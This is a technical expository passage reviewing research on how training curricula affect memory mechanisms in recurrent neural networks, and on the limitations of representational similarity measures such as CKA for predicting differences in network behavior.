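The function F and its weights are the same at every step. The network can't access an input from ten steps ago, so anything it still needs from that input must be in the hidden state.

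If the network has 200 units, its hidden state is a point in a 200-dimensional space, and the point moves from step to step. A fixed point is a state that F leaves unchanged while the input stays constant. If nearby states move towards it, the fixed point is stable, and the network can use it to store a memory indefinitely. A limit cycle is a closed loop that the state travels around repeatedly. A slow point is almost a fixed point. The state moves so little at each step that the network can use it as a memory, provided the delay ends before the state has drifted too far.

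Haviv and colleagues measure the drift by the hidden-state speed, the distance that the state moves in one step:

S(h, I) = ‖F(h, I) − h‖

(This is the speed of the state while the network works through an input. It has nothing to do with how fast the network learns.)

Suppose a network answers correctly as long as its state stays within 1 unit of where it started. The state drifts steadily by 0.02 units per step in network A and by 0.0005 in network B. After 20 steps, A has moved 0.4 units and B has moved 0.01, so both answer correctly. After 1,000 steps, A has moved 20 units and B has moved 0.5, so only B still answers correctly. Accuracy on delays of up to 20 steps therefore can't distinguish the two networks.

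### Adding classes or lengthening delays

In the task Haviv and colleagues designed, the network receives a series of 20 images. One is a handwritten digit or a photograph from CIFAR-10, and the rest are noise. More than four steps after this picture, a trigger arrives through a separate input, and the network has to output which of ten classes the picture belongs to. At all other steps it has to output "null". The times of the picture and the trigger vary at random.

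The team used two standard designs, the GRU and the LSTM, whose gates control how much of the old state is kept at each step. When trained on the full task from the start, the networks ended up outputting "null" at every step, and further training didn't help. Two curricula worked. The vocabulary curriculum began with two classes and gradually added the other eight. The delay curriculum began with trials of 6 steps and gradually lengthened them to 20.

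At the trained delays, the two curricula gave similar accuracy on test pictures, though not quite equal:

| Network and pictures | Delay curriculum | Vocabulary curriculum |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM, digits | 97.3% | 95.2% |
| GRU, photographs | 72.0% | 69.8% |
| LSTM, photographs | 71.2% | 69.8% |

The delay curriculum was slightly ahead, so some of its advantage at longer delays could come from better training in general. But the LSTMs trained on photographs also had better memory at longer delays with the delay curriculum, even though the vocabulary curriculum gave slightly higher accuracy on the training pictures (97.1% against 96.8%). The delay curriculum gave better memory at longer delays for both designs and both sets of pictures.

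Accuracy fell with longer delays under both curricula, but not to chance. If every class had a stable fixed point, a longer delay would do no harm, and if no class had one, the information should eventually vanish, so only some classes seem to have had one. When Haviv and colleagues plotted the hidden states of networks trained on digits, they saw ten separate clouds at a delay of 20 steps, one for each digit. By 1,000 steps, some clouds had shrunk to a single point and others had disappeared.

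### Finding slow points and tracing their history

To find the slow points, the team ran each trained network with a delay of 15 steps and averaged its hidden states for each class. Starting from each average, they kept the weights fixed and used gradient descent to adjust the hidden state until no small change would lower the speed S further. The input during the search was the average of the noise images. For every class, the search ended at a slow point where the network's output was the correct label.

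The speed of a class's slow point predicted how well the network would remember that class, with slower points linked to higher accuracy after 1,000 steps for digits and after 500 for photographs. This was true under both curricula, with ten networks for digits and five for photographs. Networks trained with the delay curriculum had slower points on average, consistent with their better memory. The relation also appeared when networks learned, without any curriculum, to judge whether two pictures belong to the same class, so hidden-state speed reflects more than the choice of curriculum.

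The team then tracked the slow points backwards through training. They started from each slow point in the final network and searched near it in the network from one training step earlier, then repeated the search one step further back each time. One update changes the weights very little, so the slow point shouldn't have moved far. Under the delay curriculum, the points became slower gradually throughout training. Under the vocabulary curriculum, all the tracked speeds jumped whenever a new class was added.

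A new class got its slow point from an existing class. In one network, the slow point for class 8 had previously belonged to class 5, and accuracy on class 5 then fell more than accuracy on the other classes. Haviv and colleagues examined every such event in three training runs and found that the class that supplied the slow point typically lost more accuracy than the rest. This explains why adding classes could harm memory. The explanation concerns the order of training, since both curricula end with the same task.

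The vocabulary networks might have caught up with more training, since they had practiced with all ten classes only after the last one arrived. If lack of time were the whole explanation, the earliest classes should have had the slowest points, and they didn't. This is only weak evidence against the idea, because each new class also disturbed the older ones. Those disturbances stop once the last class has arrived, and the points might then slow down gradually, as they do under the delay curriculum. Haviv and colleagues didn't extend the vocabulary runs far enough to find out.

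### Penalizing speed

A correlation between speed and memory could have a common cause. For example, some networks might separate the classes more widely, which could lead to both slower points and better memory. Haviv and colleagues therefore changed the speed directly. After 140,000 steps of ordinary training, they trained the networks for another 5,000 steps with the loss

L′ = L + λ Σᵢ S(ξᵢ)

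Here L is the ordinary loss, ξᵢ is a representative state for class i, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. They set ξᵢ to either the class's slow point or its average hidden state, which is easier to compute. As a control, they trained the same network for 5,000 more steps without the penalty.

With the penalty, the slow points became slower and memory at long delays improved greatly, while accuracy at the trained delays hardly changed. The improvement appeared with both choices of ξᵢ and for both curricula. The control shows that the extra training alone didn't cause the improvement, but 5,000 steps is less than 4% of the original run, so much longer training might have a different effect.

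This experiment makes it much more likely that slow points cause lasting memories. The penalty lowers speed by changing the weights, which may also change how strongly the network pulls nearby states back towards the slow point, so the experiment doesn't fully isolate the effect of speed. But a common cause of low speed and lasting memories would not explain why memory improves when training deliberately lowers the speed.

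The result also suggests that the two curricula produced fairly similar networks, which seem to use the same algorithm with different settings. Both kinds of network stored each class at a slow point, and a short period of extra training transformed their memory. As in the conflict tests on text classifiers, a modest internal difference can produce a large gap in accuracy.

A search for slow points can't detect every kind of memory. Qian and Pehlevan (2025), in *Discovering Alternative Solutions Beyond the Simplicity Bias in Recurrent Neural Networks*, trained 40 ordinary networks to add up one of two input streams, depending on a cue. All 40 kept the running total along lines of slow points, regardless of the seed or the size of the starting weights. They then trained new networks with a penalty for activity that a linear formula could use to predict an earlier network's activity. These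 networks still solved the task but kept the total in oscillating patterns rather than at slow points. Networks that had to remember three separate bits also did so without stable fixed points. So if a search finds no slow points that match the memories, the network may be storing them in another way. Haviv and colleagues avoided this problem because their search found a matching slow point for every class.

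### Slow neurons or slow networks

Slow dynamics can come from the individual neurons or from the connections between them. Khajehabdollahi, Zeraati and colleagues (2023), in *Emergent mechanisms for long timescales depend on training curriculum and affect performance*, found two curricula that lead to different combinations of the two. In their networks of 500 neurons, neuron i has the activity

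rᵢ(t) = f[(1 − 1/τᵢ) rᵢ(t−1) + (1/τᵢ) xᵢ(t)]

where xᵢ(t) is the total input from outside and from the other neurons, and f leaves positive values unchanged and shrinks negative ones to a tenth. The number τᵢ is the single-neuron timescale, which training adjusts along with the weights. With τ = 1 the neuron keeps nothing of its own previous activity. With τ = 2 it keeps half at each step, so about 3% remains after five steps if no input arrives. With τ = 10, 59% remains.

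The network-mediated timescale, τ_net, describes how long a neuron's activity stays correlated with its own past when the neuron is part of the network. It can be long even if τ = 1 for every neuron. In a ring of 30 neurons, each of which passes its activity on to the next, a signal returns to its starting point after 30 steps, although no neuron held it for more than one. To estimate τ_net, the team fed random bits into the network and measured how quickly the correlation between each neuron's current and later activity decayed as the number of steps between them grew.

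Both tasks give the network one bit per step and require an answer at every step. In N-parity, the network outputs whether the last N bits contain an odd number of ones. In N-delayed match-to-sample, it outputs whether the current bit equals the one N − 1 steps earlier. For example, after the bits 1, 0, 1, 1 with N = 3, the parity answer is "even" because the last three bits contain two ones. The matching answer is "no" because the current bit is 1 and the bit two steps earlier was 0.

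Without a curriculum, the networks had difficulty learning the task when N was larger than about 10. Both curricula started with N = 2 and increased N by one whenever the network reached 98% accuracy. In the single-head curriculum, the network had to solve the task only for the current N. In the multi-head curriculum, the network gained a new output, or "head", for each N and had to keep solving the task for every earlier N. At N = 30, it had to give 29 answers at every step.

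The team trained four networks for each task and curriculum. A run ended after 1,000 passes through the data, after three days, or when the network had solved N = 101.

| | Single-head | Multi-head |
|---|---|---|
| Largest N reliably reached, parity | about 35 | at least 100 |
| Largest N reliably reached, matching | about 90 | at least 100 |
| Average τ as N increased | rose | fell towards 1 |
| Average τ_net as N increased | rose | rose, then leveled off |

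The multi-head networks learned more in the same time, even though their task looks harder. They also needed fewer passes through the data to reach 98% accuracy at each N.

The trend in τ is strong evidence against a pure speed effect. Both curricula move on to the next N when a network reaches 98% accuracy, so we can compare the networks at that point for the same N. As N increases, timescales rise in the single-head networks and fall in the multi-head ones. A difference in speed alone would not produce opposite trends. If the trends continued, training a single-head network on still larger N would make it less like a multi-head one.

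The single-head networks moved to the next N as soon as they reached 98%, so nobody knows whether their neurons would have become faster again if they had stayed at one N for much longer.

The two kinds of network looked alike by some other measures. As N increased, the summed activity of all the neurons slowed by comparable amounts under both curricula, and the number of dimensions needed to describe the activity grew similarly. Neither measure would have revealed that the slowness had different sources in the two kinds of network.

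### Fixing timescales and removing neurons

Khajehabdollahi and colleagues tested whether the networks needed long single-neuron timescales by fixing every neuron's timescale, τ, at 1, 2 or 3 and training only the weights. Under the single-head curriculum, networks with any of these fixed values did significantly worse on parity than networks with trainable timescales. Under the multi-head curriculum, networks with τ = 1 did as well as those with trainable timescales, while those with τ = 2 or 3 did much worse. So multi-head networks can learn the task without any memory inside individual neurons, but single-head networks benefit from it.

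That experiment changes what a network can learn from the beginning, so it doesn't show what a finished network relies on. For this, the team took networks trained up to N = 30 and removed the 20 neurons with the longest timescales or the 20 with the shortest. They measured the damage by relative accuracy,

(accuracy afterwards − 0.5) / (accuracy before − 0.5)

which is 1 for no damage and 0 for a fall to guessing. A drop from 98% to 74%, for example, gives 0.5. Single-head networks suffered much more from the loss of their slowest neurons than from the loss of their fastest. Multi-head networks were more robust overall, and they suffered more from the loss of their fastest neurons. At small N, removing individual neurons had almost no effect under either curriculum, so this difference would have been invisible on easy versions of the task.

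The team also added random noise to the trained networks' connection weights or timescales, in proportion to their overall size. Multi-head networks withstood both kinds of noise better. The result for the weights is surprising because these networks' memory depends on their connections. The researchers also took networks that had reached N = 16 and trained them for 20 passes on a larger N, skipping the values in between. Multi-head networks did better for at least the next ten values of N.

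The noise and retraining tests are less informative about mechanisms than the other two experiments, because two networks that store a memory in the same way can still differ in how much noise they tolerate or how easily they learn something new. Fixing τ and removing neurons give direct evidence about where the memory is stored.

### A change of order or a change of objective?

The multi-head curriculum changes what the network has to do as well as the order in which it learns. A single-head network training at N = 30 isn't rewarded for solving N = 29, and it loses the ability to solve smaller N. When the team froze such networks and retrained only the output layer, they still couldn't do the smaller tasks, so the hidden state lacked some of the necessary information, at least in a form that a linear output could use. Because the two curricula differ in their objectives and in the largest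 N they reach, their different timescales don't isolate the effect of order.

Two side experiments keep the objective but remove the curriculum, and they suggest that the objective matters more. In the first, networks were each trained on a single value of N, and their single-neuron timescales rose with N, much as they did under the single-head curriculum. In the second, networks with 19 or 39 heads were trained on all of them from the start. These networks learned small N before large N even though the training didn't impose that order, but they took longer than networks that followed the multi-head curriculum.

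So when the objective stayed the same, imposing an order mainly sped up learning or let the network reach a larger N, whereas changing the objective changed where the network kept its memory. This reading is plausible but incomplete, because the comparison with 19 and 39 heads covered accuracy and training time but not timescales. If those networks also had τ close to 1, the evidence that order mainly affects learning speed would be much stronger.

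Networks trained with an intermediate objective also fit this account. They had ten heads at a time, and each stage of training shifted the set to larger N, dropping the smallest. The networks' timescales lay between those of the single-head and multi-head networks, so a network can rely partly on slow neurons and partly on its connections.

### Responding before the second cue

A third study, *Structured experience shapes strategy learning and neural dynamics* (Bowler, Azhar and colleagues, 2025), connects the choice of curriculum to a specific error. Bowler, Azhar and colleagues trained recurrent networks and mice on the same timing task. The study has since appeared in *Nature Neuroscience* (University of Utah Health, *New Study Uses Neural Networks to Reveal How Experience Shapes Learning*, 2026).

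On each trial the learner receives two cues, separated by a gap. Each cue lasts either 2 seconds (short) or 5 seconds (long). The learner should respond after the second cue if one cue is short and the other long, and do nothing if both are short. For the mice, the cue was an odor and the response was a lick at a water spout.

Twelve networks trained on the full task for 1,000 blocks of four trials. Another twelve spent the first 300 blocks on a simpler task, a kind of preparation animal trainers call shaping. This task left out the short-short trials, so responding was always correct and only the timing mattered. The shaped networks then trained on the full task for 700 blocks and learned to solve it without error. The unshaped networks tended to respond too early on long-short trials, right after the first cue. Their correct responses were also too weak for any cutoff to separate them from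 the mistakes.

The team explained this error by searching for fixed points with the cue on and with the cue off. In the unshaped networks, the state drifts towards one fixed point while the cue is on and back towards another while it is off. The cue-on point lies where the output is high, so a longer cue brings the network closer to responding.

A made-up example shows why such a network makes this mistake. Suppose x starts at 0. While the cue is on, x approaches 1, and its distance from 1 shrinks by a factor of e every 3 seconds. While the cue is off, x shrinks towards 0 at the same rate. The gap lasts 3 seconds, and the network responds at the end of a cue if x is above 0.7.

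| Trial | x after first cue | x after second cue | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-short | 0.49 | 0.58 | No response, correct |
| Short-long | 0.49 | 0.84 | Responds after second cue, correct |
| Long-short | 0.81 | 0.64 | Responds after first cue, wrong |

In the real networks, the mistaken response was larger when the state at the end of the first cue was closer to the cue-on fixed point.

In the shaped networks, by contrast, the state moved around a limit cycle while the cue was off, and a fixed point pulled it away from the cycle while the cue was on. The limit cycle had formed by the end of shaping, before the networks were given any short-short trials. The state's position on the cycle encoded how much of the trial had passed, while movement in another direction controlled the response. Bowler and colleagues tested this by training a simple classifier to read the elapsed time from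 the hidden state on one type of trial, then applying it to the other types. The classifier did much better in shaped networks than in unshaped ones. A shaped network could thus keep track of time through a long first cue without responding to it.

### Why an easier task isn't always a good start

Bowler and colleagues also tried two simpler kinds of shaping. Ten networks trained first on only short-long trials. They learned to respond after any long cue, which is always correct on those trials. After training on the full task, they did no better than unshaped networks. Eleven others trained first on only long-short trials. Some performed almost as well as the fully shaped networks, but many failed. The network state followed a ring in the successful networks but not in the failed ones.

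The long-short networks differed only in their starting weights and the randomness of training, so this curriculum leads to more than one mechanism. Turner, Dabholkar and Barak (2021), in *Charting and Navigating the Space of Solutions for Recurrent Neural Networks*, also found that networks with identical settings can hold a memory either at slow points or in limit cycles. Shaping may change the chance of reaching the better solution. All the networks with full shaping reached it, as did some of the long-short networks, but none of the short-long ones did.

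*Effect of experience on context-dependent learning in recurrent networks* (Bowler, 2024) reports that networks trained first on an easier task, responding to a single cue, were worse at learning the full task, although the early training had given them a similar sequence of neural activity.

Mice can't learn this task without shaping, so the mouse experiment compared two kinds. Sixteen mice practiced on both short-long and long-short trials, and four on short-long trials only. After eight days of the full task, the second group performed significantly worse. These mice kept licking after any long cue, which is correct on the short-short trials (half the total) and the short-long trials but wrong on every long-short trial, for a score of 75%.

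### Errors as a fingerprint

The errors reveal the strategy because they all fall on long-short trials. The 75% score alone is weak evidence of strategy, since a mouse that knew the task but lost concentration on a quarter of its trials would score the same. The networks that trained first on short-long trials made the same kind of error, which is better evidence of a shared strategy than similar accuracy would be.

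Many internal processes could produce a response to every long cue, so a shared strategy doesn't imply a shared mechanism. Bowler and colleagues therefore recorded from the medial entorhinal cortex, a brain area that mice need for this task. In mice with only short-long practice, a classifier that read elapsed time from neural activity transferred less well between trial types, as predicted from the networks. This is modest support for a shared mechanism, because the recordings came from only four mice in each group.

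The successful learners also used a shortcut. The team tested shaped networks and three well-trained mice with cues they had never encountered: two long cues, two 3.5-second cues, and a single 10-second cue. A learner that compared the two durations would withhold its response when they were equal, but the networks and the mice responded in all three cases. They had apparently learned to respond at the right time if any cue was long enough, which gives the correct answer on every trial type used in training.

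These unfamiliar trials are less useful than the long-short trials for telling the shaped mechanism from the unshaped one, even though the long-short trials were part of ordinary training. A network that drifts towards a response during any cue would presumably respond to a 10-second cue as well.

### Would the unshaped networks have caught up?

By the end of the 1,000 blocks, the error of the unshaped networks had almost stopped changing. The limit cycle had appeared within 300 blocks of shaping, but it was still not prominent in the unshaped networks after all 1,000. This makes it less likely that the unshaped networks were just learning the same solution more slowly, but a level error curve doesn't rule that out.

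Kurtkaya, Dinc and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamical phases of short-term memory mechanisms in RNNs*, observed a network move from one mechanism to another during ordinary training. The network had to keep its output at 0 for a set delay and then switch to 1. After the first sudden change in the loss, it timed the delay with a line of slow points. With more training, the line gradually curved and eventually became a limit cycle. Comparing an early checkpoint with a late one would therefore have shown two mechanisms, even though both came from the same training run. The unshaped networks of Bowler and colleagues might also develop a limit cycle if they trained for much longer.

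However, reducing the learning rate can change which mechanism a network learns, not just how quickly it learns. Kurtkaya and colleagues found that, for a given delay, networks tended to form limit cycles at high learning rates and slow points at low ones. Their analysis of a toy model suggests that the highest learning rate at which slow points can form falls with the fourth to fifth power of the delay, so doubling the delay lowers it by a factor of 16 to 32. A fair test of the unshaped networks would need both longer runs and several learning rates.

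It would also need to keep the mix of trials the same. Shaping replaced 300 mixed blocks with blocks in which every trial required a response, so the shaped networks received 2,600 such trials and the unshaped ones 2,000. Bengio and colleagues dealt with a similar problem by giving a control network the easy and hard examples mixed together. A control could likewise receive the shaped networks' 4,000 trials in random order. If it also developed a limit cycle, the mix of trials would be responsible rather than the order.

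Small details of the task can matter as much as the curriculum. When Kurtkaya and colleagues added a 30-millisecond period after the response, most networks learned limit cycles instead of settling at stable points, but performed similarly. In the original task, networks with slow points and networks with limit cycles gave equivalent outputs during a trial. When the researchers let them run past the end of the trial, however, the slow-point networks settled into a steady state, while the limit-cycle networks repeated the whole sequence.

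## Whether CKA scores track differences in behavior

Centered kernel alignment (CKA), probably the most popular similarity score, works on any two networks that accept the same inputs, while a search for slow points works only on networks whose state changes from step to step. Used carefully, CKA can show that a change to training altered a network's representations, but it is much worse at showing whether the network's behavior changed.

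### How to calculate linear CKA

Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed CKA as a way to compare neural networks. Neurons in separately trained networks don't come in matching pairs, so the method compares relations between inputs instead. It checks whether both networks represent the same pairs of inputs as similar. The calculation for one layer of each network has four steps:

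1. Run both networks on the same n inputs and record the activity of the chosen layers. This gives a matrix X for the first network, with one row per input and one column per neuron, and a matrix Y for the second. The two layers can have different numbers of neurons.
2. Center the data by subtracting each column's mean, so that every neuron has an average activity of zero.
3. Compute K = XXᵀ and L = YYᵀ, which both have n rows and n columns. The entry Kᵢⱼ is the dot product of the first network's representations of inputs i and j, which is large if the network represents them similarly.
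4. Multiply each entry of K by the matching entry of L, add up the products, and normalize the sum:

CKA(X, Y) = Σᵢⱼ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √(Σᵢⱼ Kᵢⱼ² · Σᵢⱼ Lᵢⱼ²)

The score is 1 if K and L are proportional. It is 0 only if no neuron in one layer correlates with any neuron in the other. "Linear" refers to the dot product in the third step, which other versions of CKA replace with another measure of how similar two inputs are.

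Rotating a representation, reordering its neurons or multiplying all its activity by the same number leaves the CKA score unchanged. Stretching some directions more than others changes the score, even though the next layer could undo the stretch with different weights. Kornblith and colleagues accept this sensitivity for two reasons. First, if a layer had at least as many neurons as there were inputs, a measure that ignored every invertible linear transformation would give almost any two representations the same score. Second, gradient descent learns faster along directions with larger variation, so the scale of a direction affects training.

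Two older methods are useful for contrast:

- Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) looks for the weighted sum of neurons in each layer that gives the highest correlation between the layers. It then looks for further pairs of sums, uncorrelated with the earlier ones, and averages the correlations. Invertible linear transformations don't affect the result. A variant, projection-weighted CCA, gives more weight to sums that account for more of a layer's activity.
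- The orthogonal Procrustes distance scales both representations to the same overall size, rotates one to fit the other as closely as possible, and adds up the squared differences that remain. It runs from 0 for a perfect fit to 2.

CKA depends mostly on the directions in which activity varies most. The principal components of a representation are its independent directions of variation, ordered by variance. CKA compares each component of one network with each component of the other and weights each match by the product of the two variances. A component with ten times the variance of another in both networks therefore counts a hundred times as much.

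Suppose a layer has one component with variance 10 and 30 components with variance 1, so the small ones hold 75% of the total variance. If we delete the 30 small components, the CKA between the original layer and what remains is √(100/130), or 0.88. The Procrustes distance is 1.0, halfway along its scale.

### Finding the corresponding layer

CKA has a good record of matching corresponding layers in two networks. Kornblith and colleagues trained ten copies of a ten-layer image classifier from different starting weights. For each layer of one network, they looked for the most similar layer of another, which should be the layer at the same depth. CKA identified the right layer 99.3% of the time, compared with 1.4% to 15.1% for variants of CCA and 45.4% for a method based on linear regression. CKA did not have this advantage in transformers, where all the measures did reasonably well.

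CKA has also helped researchers find a fault in a network. They made a classifier eight times deeper by repeating its layers, which lowered its accuracy. More than half of the layers then had representations very similar to the last one. When the researchers trained a simple classifier on each layer's representations, accuracy stopped improving less than halfway through the network. This separate test confirmed what the similarity scores had suggested, that the later layers were contributing almost nothing.

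Layers at different depths differ a great deal. Two training runs that end at the same loss may differ much less at any given layer, so matching corresponding layers across the runs is a fairly easy test.

### Testing similarity scores against accuracy

*Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (Ding, Denain and Steinhardt, 2021) proposes that a useful similarity measure should be both sensitive and specific. A sensitive measure responds to changes that alter what a network can do, and a specific one doesn't respond to other changes.

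The first test of specificity used five pairs of BERT models, each pair pretrained with two different seeds. By projection-weighted CCA, layer 7 of one model was further from layer 7 of the other than from any other layer in its own model, so changing the seed had a much larger effect than changing the layer. CKA did much better and could distinguish layer 7 of the second model from layers 4 and 10 of the first. The Procrustes distance performed between the two and could distinguish layers four or five apart.

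To test sensitivity, Ding and colleagues deleted the principal components of BERT's last layer one by one, starting with the smallest. A linear probe trained on the full representation classified the sentiment of sentences with 80% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. Ding and colleagues counted a deletion as detectable once the distance between the original and reduced representations exceeded the distance between representations from two networks trained with different seeds.

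| Measure | Components deleted before the change was detectable | Probe accuracy by then |
|---|---|---|
| Projection-weighted CCA | about 55% | 75% |
| Procrustes distance | about 85% | 70% |
| CKA | 97% | 63% |

The probe had lost more than half of its advantage over guessing by the time the change in CKA exceeded the difference between two seeds. This happened because CKA weights components by variance, and some of the information about sentiment lies in components with little variance.

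Ding and colleagues then combined both requirements into a single number. They used the most accurate representation in a set as a reference. For every other representation, they computed its distance from the reference and its gap in accuracy, then reported the rank correlation between the two. The correlation is high if the more distant representations have larger accuracy gaps.

| What varied | Accuracy on | Procrustes | CKA | Projection-weighted CCA |
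|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer and pretraining seed | Sentiment probe | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Deleted components and pretraining seed | Sentiment probe | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Fine-tuning seed | HANS word-overlap conflicts | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning seed | Test with antonyms | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning seed | Test with numbers | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.03 |
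| Seed of an image classifier | Corrupted CIFAR-10 images | 0.06 | 0.06 | not computed |

The correlations between CKA scores and differences in behavior are high when the comparison involves different layers or a layer with parts missing. They are much lower for the same layer in networks that differ only in their random seeds, which is closer to the problem of comparing two training runs.

The HANS result is the most encouraging of these. It uses the 100 fine-tuned BERT models of McCoy and colleagues, whose accuracy on word-overlap conflicts varied widely. Ding and colleagues computed the distances only from ordinary MNLI sentences, yet the distances still gave some indication of which models would fail on HANS. But the choice of layer mattered a lot. The correlation for CKA was 0.66 at layer 7 and only 0.19 at layer 12, the last layer, where it was 0.47 for the Procrustes distance and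 0.57 for projection-weighted CCA.

In a harder test, Ding and colleagues trained 100 small residual image classifiers on CIFAR-10. Their accuracy on ordinary test images was almost the same (mean 90.2%, standard deviation 0.2 points), but it varied much more on images with one of 19 kinds of corruption, such as noise, blur or fog. CKA's rank correlation with these differences in accuracy ranged from −0.15 for altered contrast to 0.16 for one kind of noise. The average was 0.057, which accounts for about 0.3% of the variation in the ranks. Among networks trained the same way and with nearly the same ordinary accuracy, CKA on ordinary images therefore barely predicts accuracy on corrupted ones.

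This test can somewhat understate how well any measure tracks behavior, because it compares only accuracies. If two networks both get 70% of the corrupted images right but fail on different ones, their gap in accuracy is zero. A large distance between them would lower the correlation, even though the networks do behave differently. The results therefore show that similarity scores predict differences in accuracy poorly, but they don't establish that the scores miss differences in behavior. Ding and colleagues also suggest that the accuracies in the hardest tests may have varied too little for any measure to track them.

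### Changing the score without changing the behavior

A network's CKA scores can also change while its behavior stays almost the same. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, prove that shifting only some of the points in a representation, all in the same direction, can greatly lower the score. Take a centered representation X and make a copy in which a share ρ of the inputs stay where they are and all the others move a distance c in the same direction. As c grows, the CKA between X and the copy approaches

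ρ/(1 − ρ) · ‖m‖²/s · √D

Here m is the average representation of the inputs that stayed, s is the average squared length of all the representations, and D is the effective number of dimensions (the number there would be if the variance were spread evenly). If half of the inputs move, ‖m‖² is 5% of s, and D is 16, the score approaches 1 × 0.05 × 4 = 0.2. Even so, the next layer's output doesn't change if its weights are at right angles to the direction of movement.

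The same theorem implies that if one input out of 10,000 moves very far and is otherwise typical, the score approaches √D/n, or 0.0004 in this example, even though the other 9,999 representations are unchanged. On real representations of CIFAR-10 images, a single image's representation had to move a long way to have this effect. When Davari and colleagues moved the representations of a larger group of images without crossing the boundaries between classes, CKA quickly fell to about zero, but a single linear classifier could still sort both the original and moved representations with more than 90% accuracy.

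They also trained a network to match CKA scores they chose. They began with an image classifier that had 85.9% accuracy and mapped the CKA between every pair of its layers. They then trained it further to match a target map while keeping its original outputs. The network reached 85.5% accuracy with the similarity between all its layers pushed up, and 85.4% with it pushed down. Other target maps were shaped like a Christmas tree, a goblin and a carrot, and accuracy stayed at 85.3% or above. They found that the network had raised its scores by moving a group of images from a single class far away from the rest, much as the theorem would suggest.

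These scores compare layers within one network, and ordinary training doesn't optimize them to form a picture of a goblin. Davari and colleagues say that they don't mean to discredit CKA and that the transformations they studied may never arise in many applications. But they cite earlier work in which the problem arose naturally, with a few dominant inputs producing the high similarity between late layers of large networks. A low score between networks trained on two curricula could likewise come from a few unusual inputs, so it's worth recalculating the score without the inputs that produce the largest activity.

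High CKA scores can also be misleading. Davari and colleagues compared a classifier trained normally on CIFAR-10 with one trained on random labels and an untrained one. The networks' early layers had fairly high CKA scores with one another, but their filters looked completely different and weren't equally useful for classification. One plausible reason is that two similar photographs remain similar after almost any first layer. In that case, much of the score reflects the photographs rather than what the networks learned.

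### Similar representations with different predictions

Two networks' representations can become more alike while their predictions agree less often. Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich (2025), in *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality*, found this in ImageNet classifiers as adversarial training got stronger. Adversarial training uses images altered to mislead a network, which makes the network less sensitive to small changes.

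The team then separated the images on which two networks agreed from those on which they disagreed, using only the most robust networks. The two networks' representations were *more* similar for the images on which they disagreed, as measured by CKA, the Procrustes distance and a measure of topology. A fourth measure, which compares each image's ten nearest neighbors in the two networks, showed slightly lower similarity for those images, by less than one neighbor.

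The disagreement seems to have come from the final classification layer. Klabunde and colleagues replaced this layer in each network with a new one trained on the same representations. The networks with new layers agreed more often than the originals, even though they were less accurate, which would normally reduce agreement. The representations were apparently similar enough to support similar predictions, but the original final layers had used them differently. It is still unexplained why the images the networks had disagreed on had more similar representations.

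This result helps reconcile two theoretical papers that seem to conflict. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) argues that representational similarity is sufficient but not necessary for functional similarity. *Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2026) shows that in two-layer linear networks either kind of similarity can occur without the other. But the two papers define function differently. In the first, functional similarity means that a later layer *could* extract the same answers from both representations, as the retrained layers more or less did. Two networks can be similar in this sense and still give different answers because their existing final layers differ. The first paper's claim also concerns representations that preserve the same structure in full. A CKA of 0.9 doesn't guarantee that, because the missing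 part may contain the small components that a task needs.

But Braun and colleagues also found that networks tolerant of noise in their weights have much less freedom in how they represent a task. If training pushes networks towards such solutions, their representations, and so similarity scores, should reveal more about what they compute.

Similarity between networks is also a poor guide to how well they perform. In *Signal-to-Noise Ratio and Sample Size Govern Representational Alignment in Neural Networks*, Umar and Laio (2026) trained pairs of two-layer linear networks on separate samples from the same noisy rule. They measured alignment by how well the closeness of two inputs in one network predicts their closeness in the other. They didn't use CKA because they consider it unsuitable for strongly curved representations.

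Let SNR be the strength of the rule relative to the noise, and let α be the number of training examples divided by the number of input dimensions. For α above 1, the correlation between what the two networks learn is

SNR / (SNR + 1/(α − 1))

With α = 2, this is 0.5 for an SNR of 1 and 0.83 for an SNR of 5, yet the networks' error on new data is the same at both SNRs. With far fewer examples than dimensions, networks trained at a lower SNR were less aligned but had lower error. Umar and Laio similarly found that alignment did not track error in small nonlinear networks.

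In another comparison, a nonlinear network had a higher error than a linear one, but closeness in the nonlinear network predicted closeness in the linear one better than the reverse. CKA can't show this difference because it gives the same score in both directions.

### The score of two unrelated representations

Even two sets of random numbers can have a CKA above 0.9. In *From Representations to Computational Trajectories*, Tang, Wu and colleagues (2026) filled two matrices with independent random numbers, each the size of a layer's activations for 200 inputs and 8,192 neurons, and found a CKA of 0.976 between them.

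When layers have many more neurons than there are inputs, random representations of any two inputs are almost at right angles, so each input resembles only itself. Both layers' similarity matrices then have large values on the diagonal and values near zero elsewhere, which makes them nearly proportional and the CKA score high. For n inputs and two layers with d neurons each, random data scores roughly d/(n + d). With about 8,200 neurons per layer, that is 0.976 for 200 inputs and 0.45 for 10,000. Real representations have most of their variance in fewer directions, so their chance level is lower, but it isn't obvious from the size of the layer.

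One remedy is debiased CKA, which ignores each input's similarity to itself by setting the diagonals of K and L to zero, and also corrects for the effects of centering. It gave a score of 0.001 in the random example. *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?* (2020) uses the same correction to calculate CKA in small batches, because storing a large network's activity for a whole dataset takes too much memory. Using more inputs also makes the score more stable. In *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024), most versions of CKA stabilized at about 10,000 images, but a version that emphasizes close neighbors needed 30,000.

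Another remedy is to measure the chance level directly, which works for any similarity score. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, shuffle the rows of Y so that each input in one network is paired with a random input in the other. They recalculate the score after each of 200 shuffles and take as a threshold τ the value that only 5% of the scores exceed. The calibrated score is then

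(s − τ) / (1 − τ)

where s is the original score, and any negative result counts as zero. A score of 0.80 becomes 0.75 if the threshold is 0.20, but only 0.33 if it is 0.70.

Searching through many layers also inflates the score. Researchers often compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the highest score, which is more likely to be high by chance when the networks have more layers. Gröger and colleagues therefore apply each shuffle to all the layers at once, record the highest score from each shuffle, and use those scores to set the threshold.

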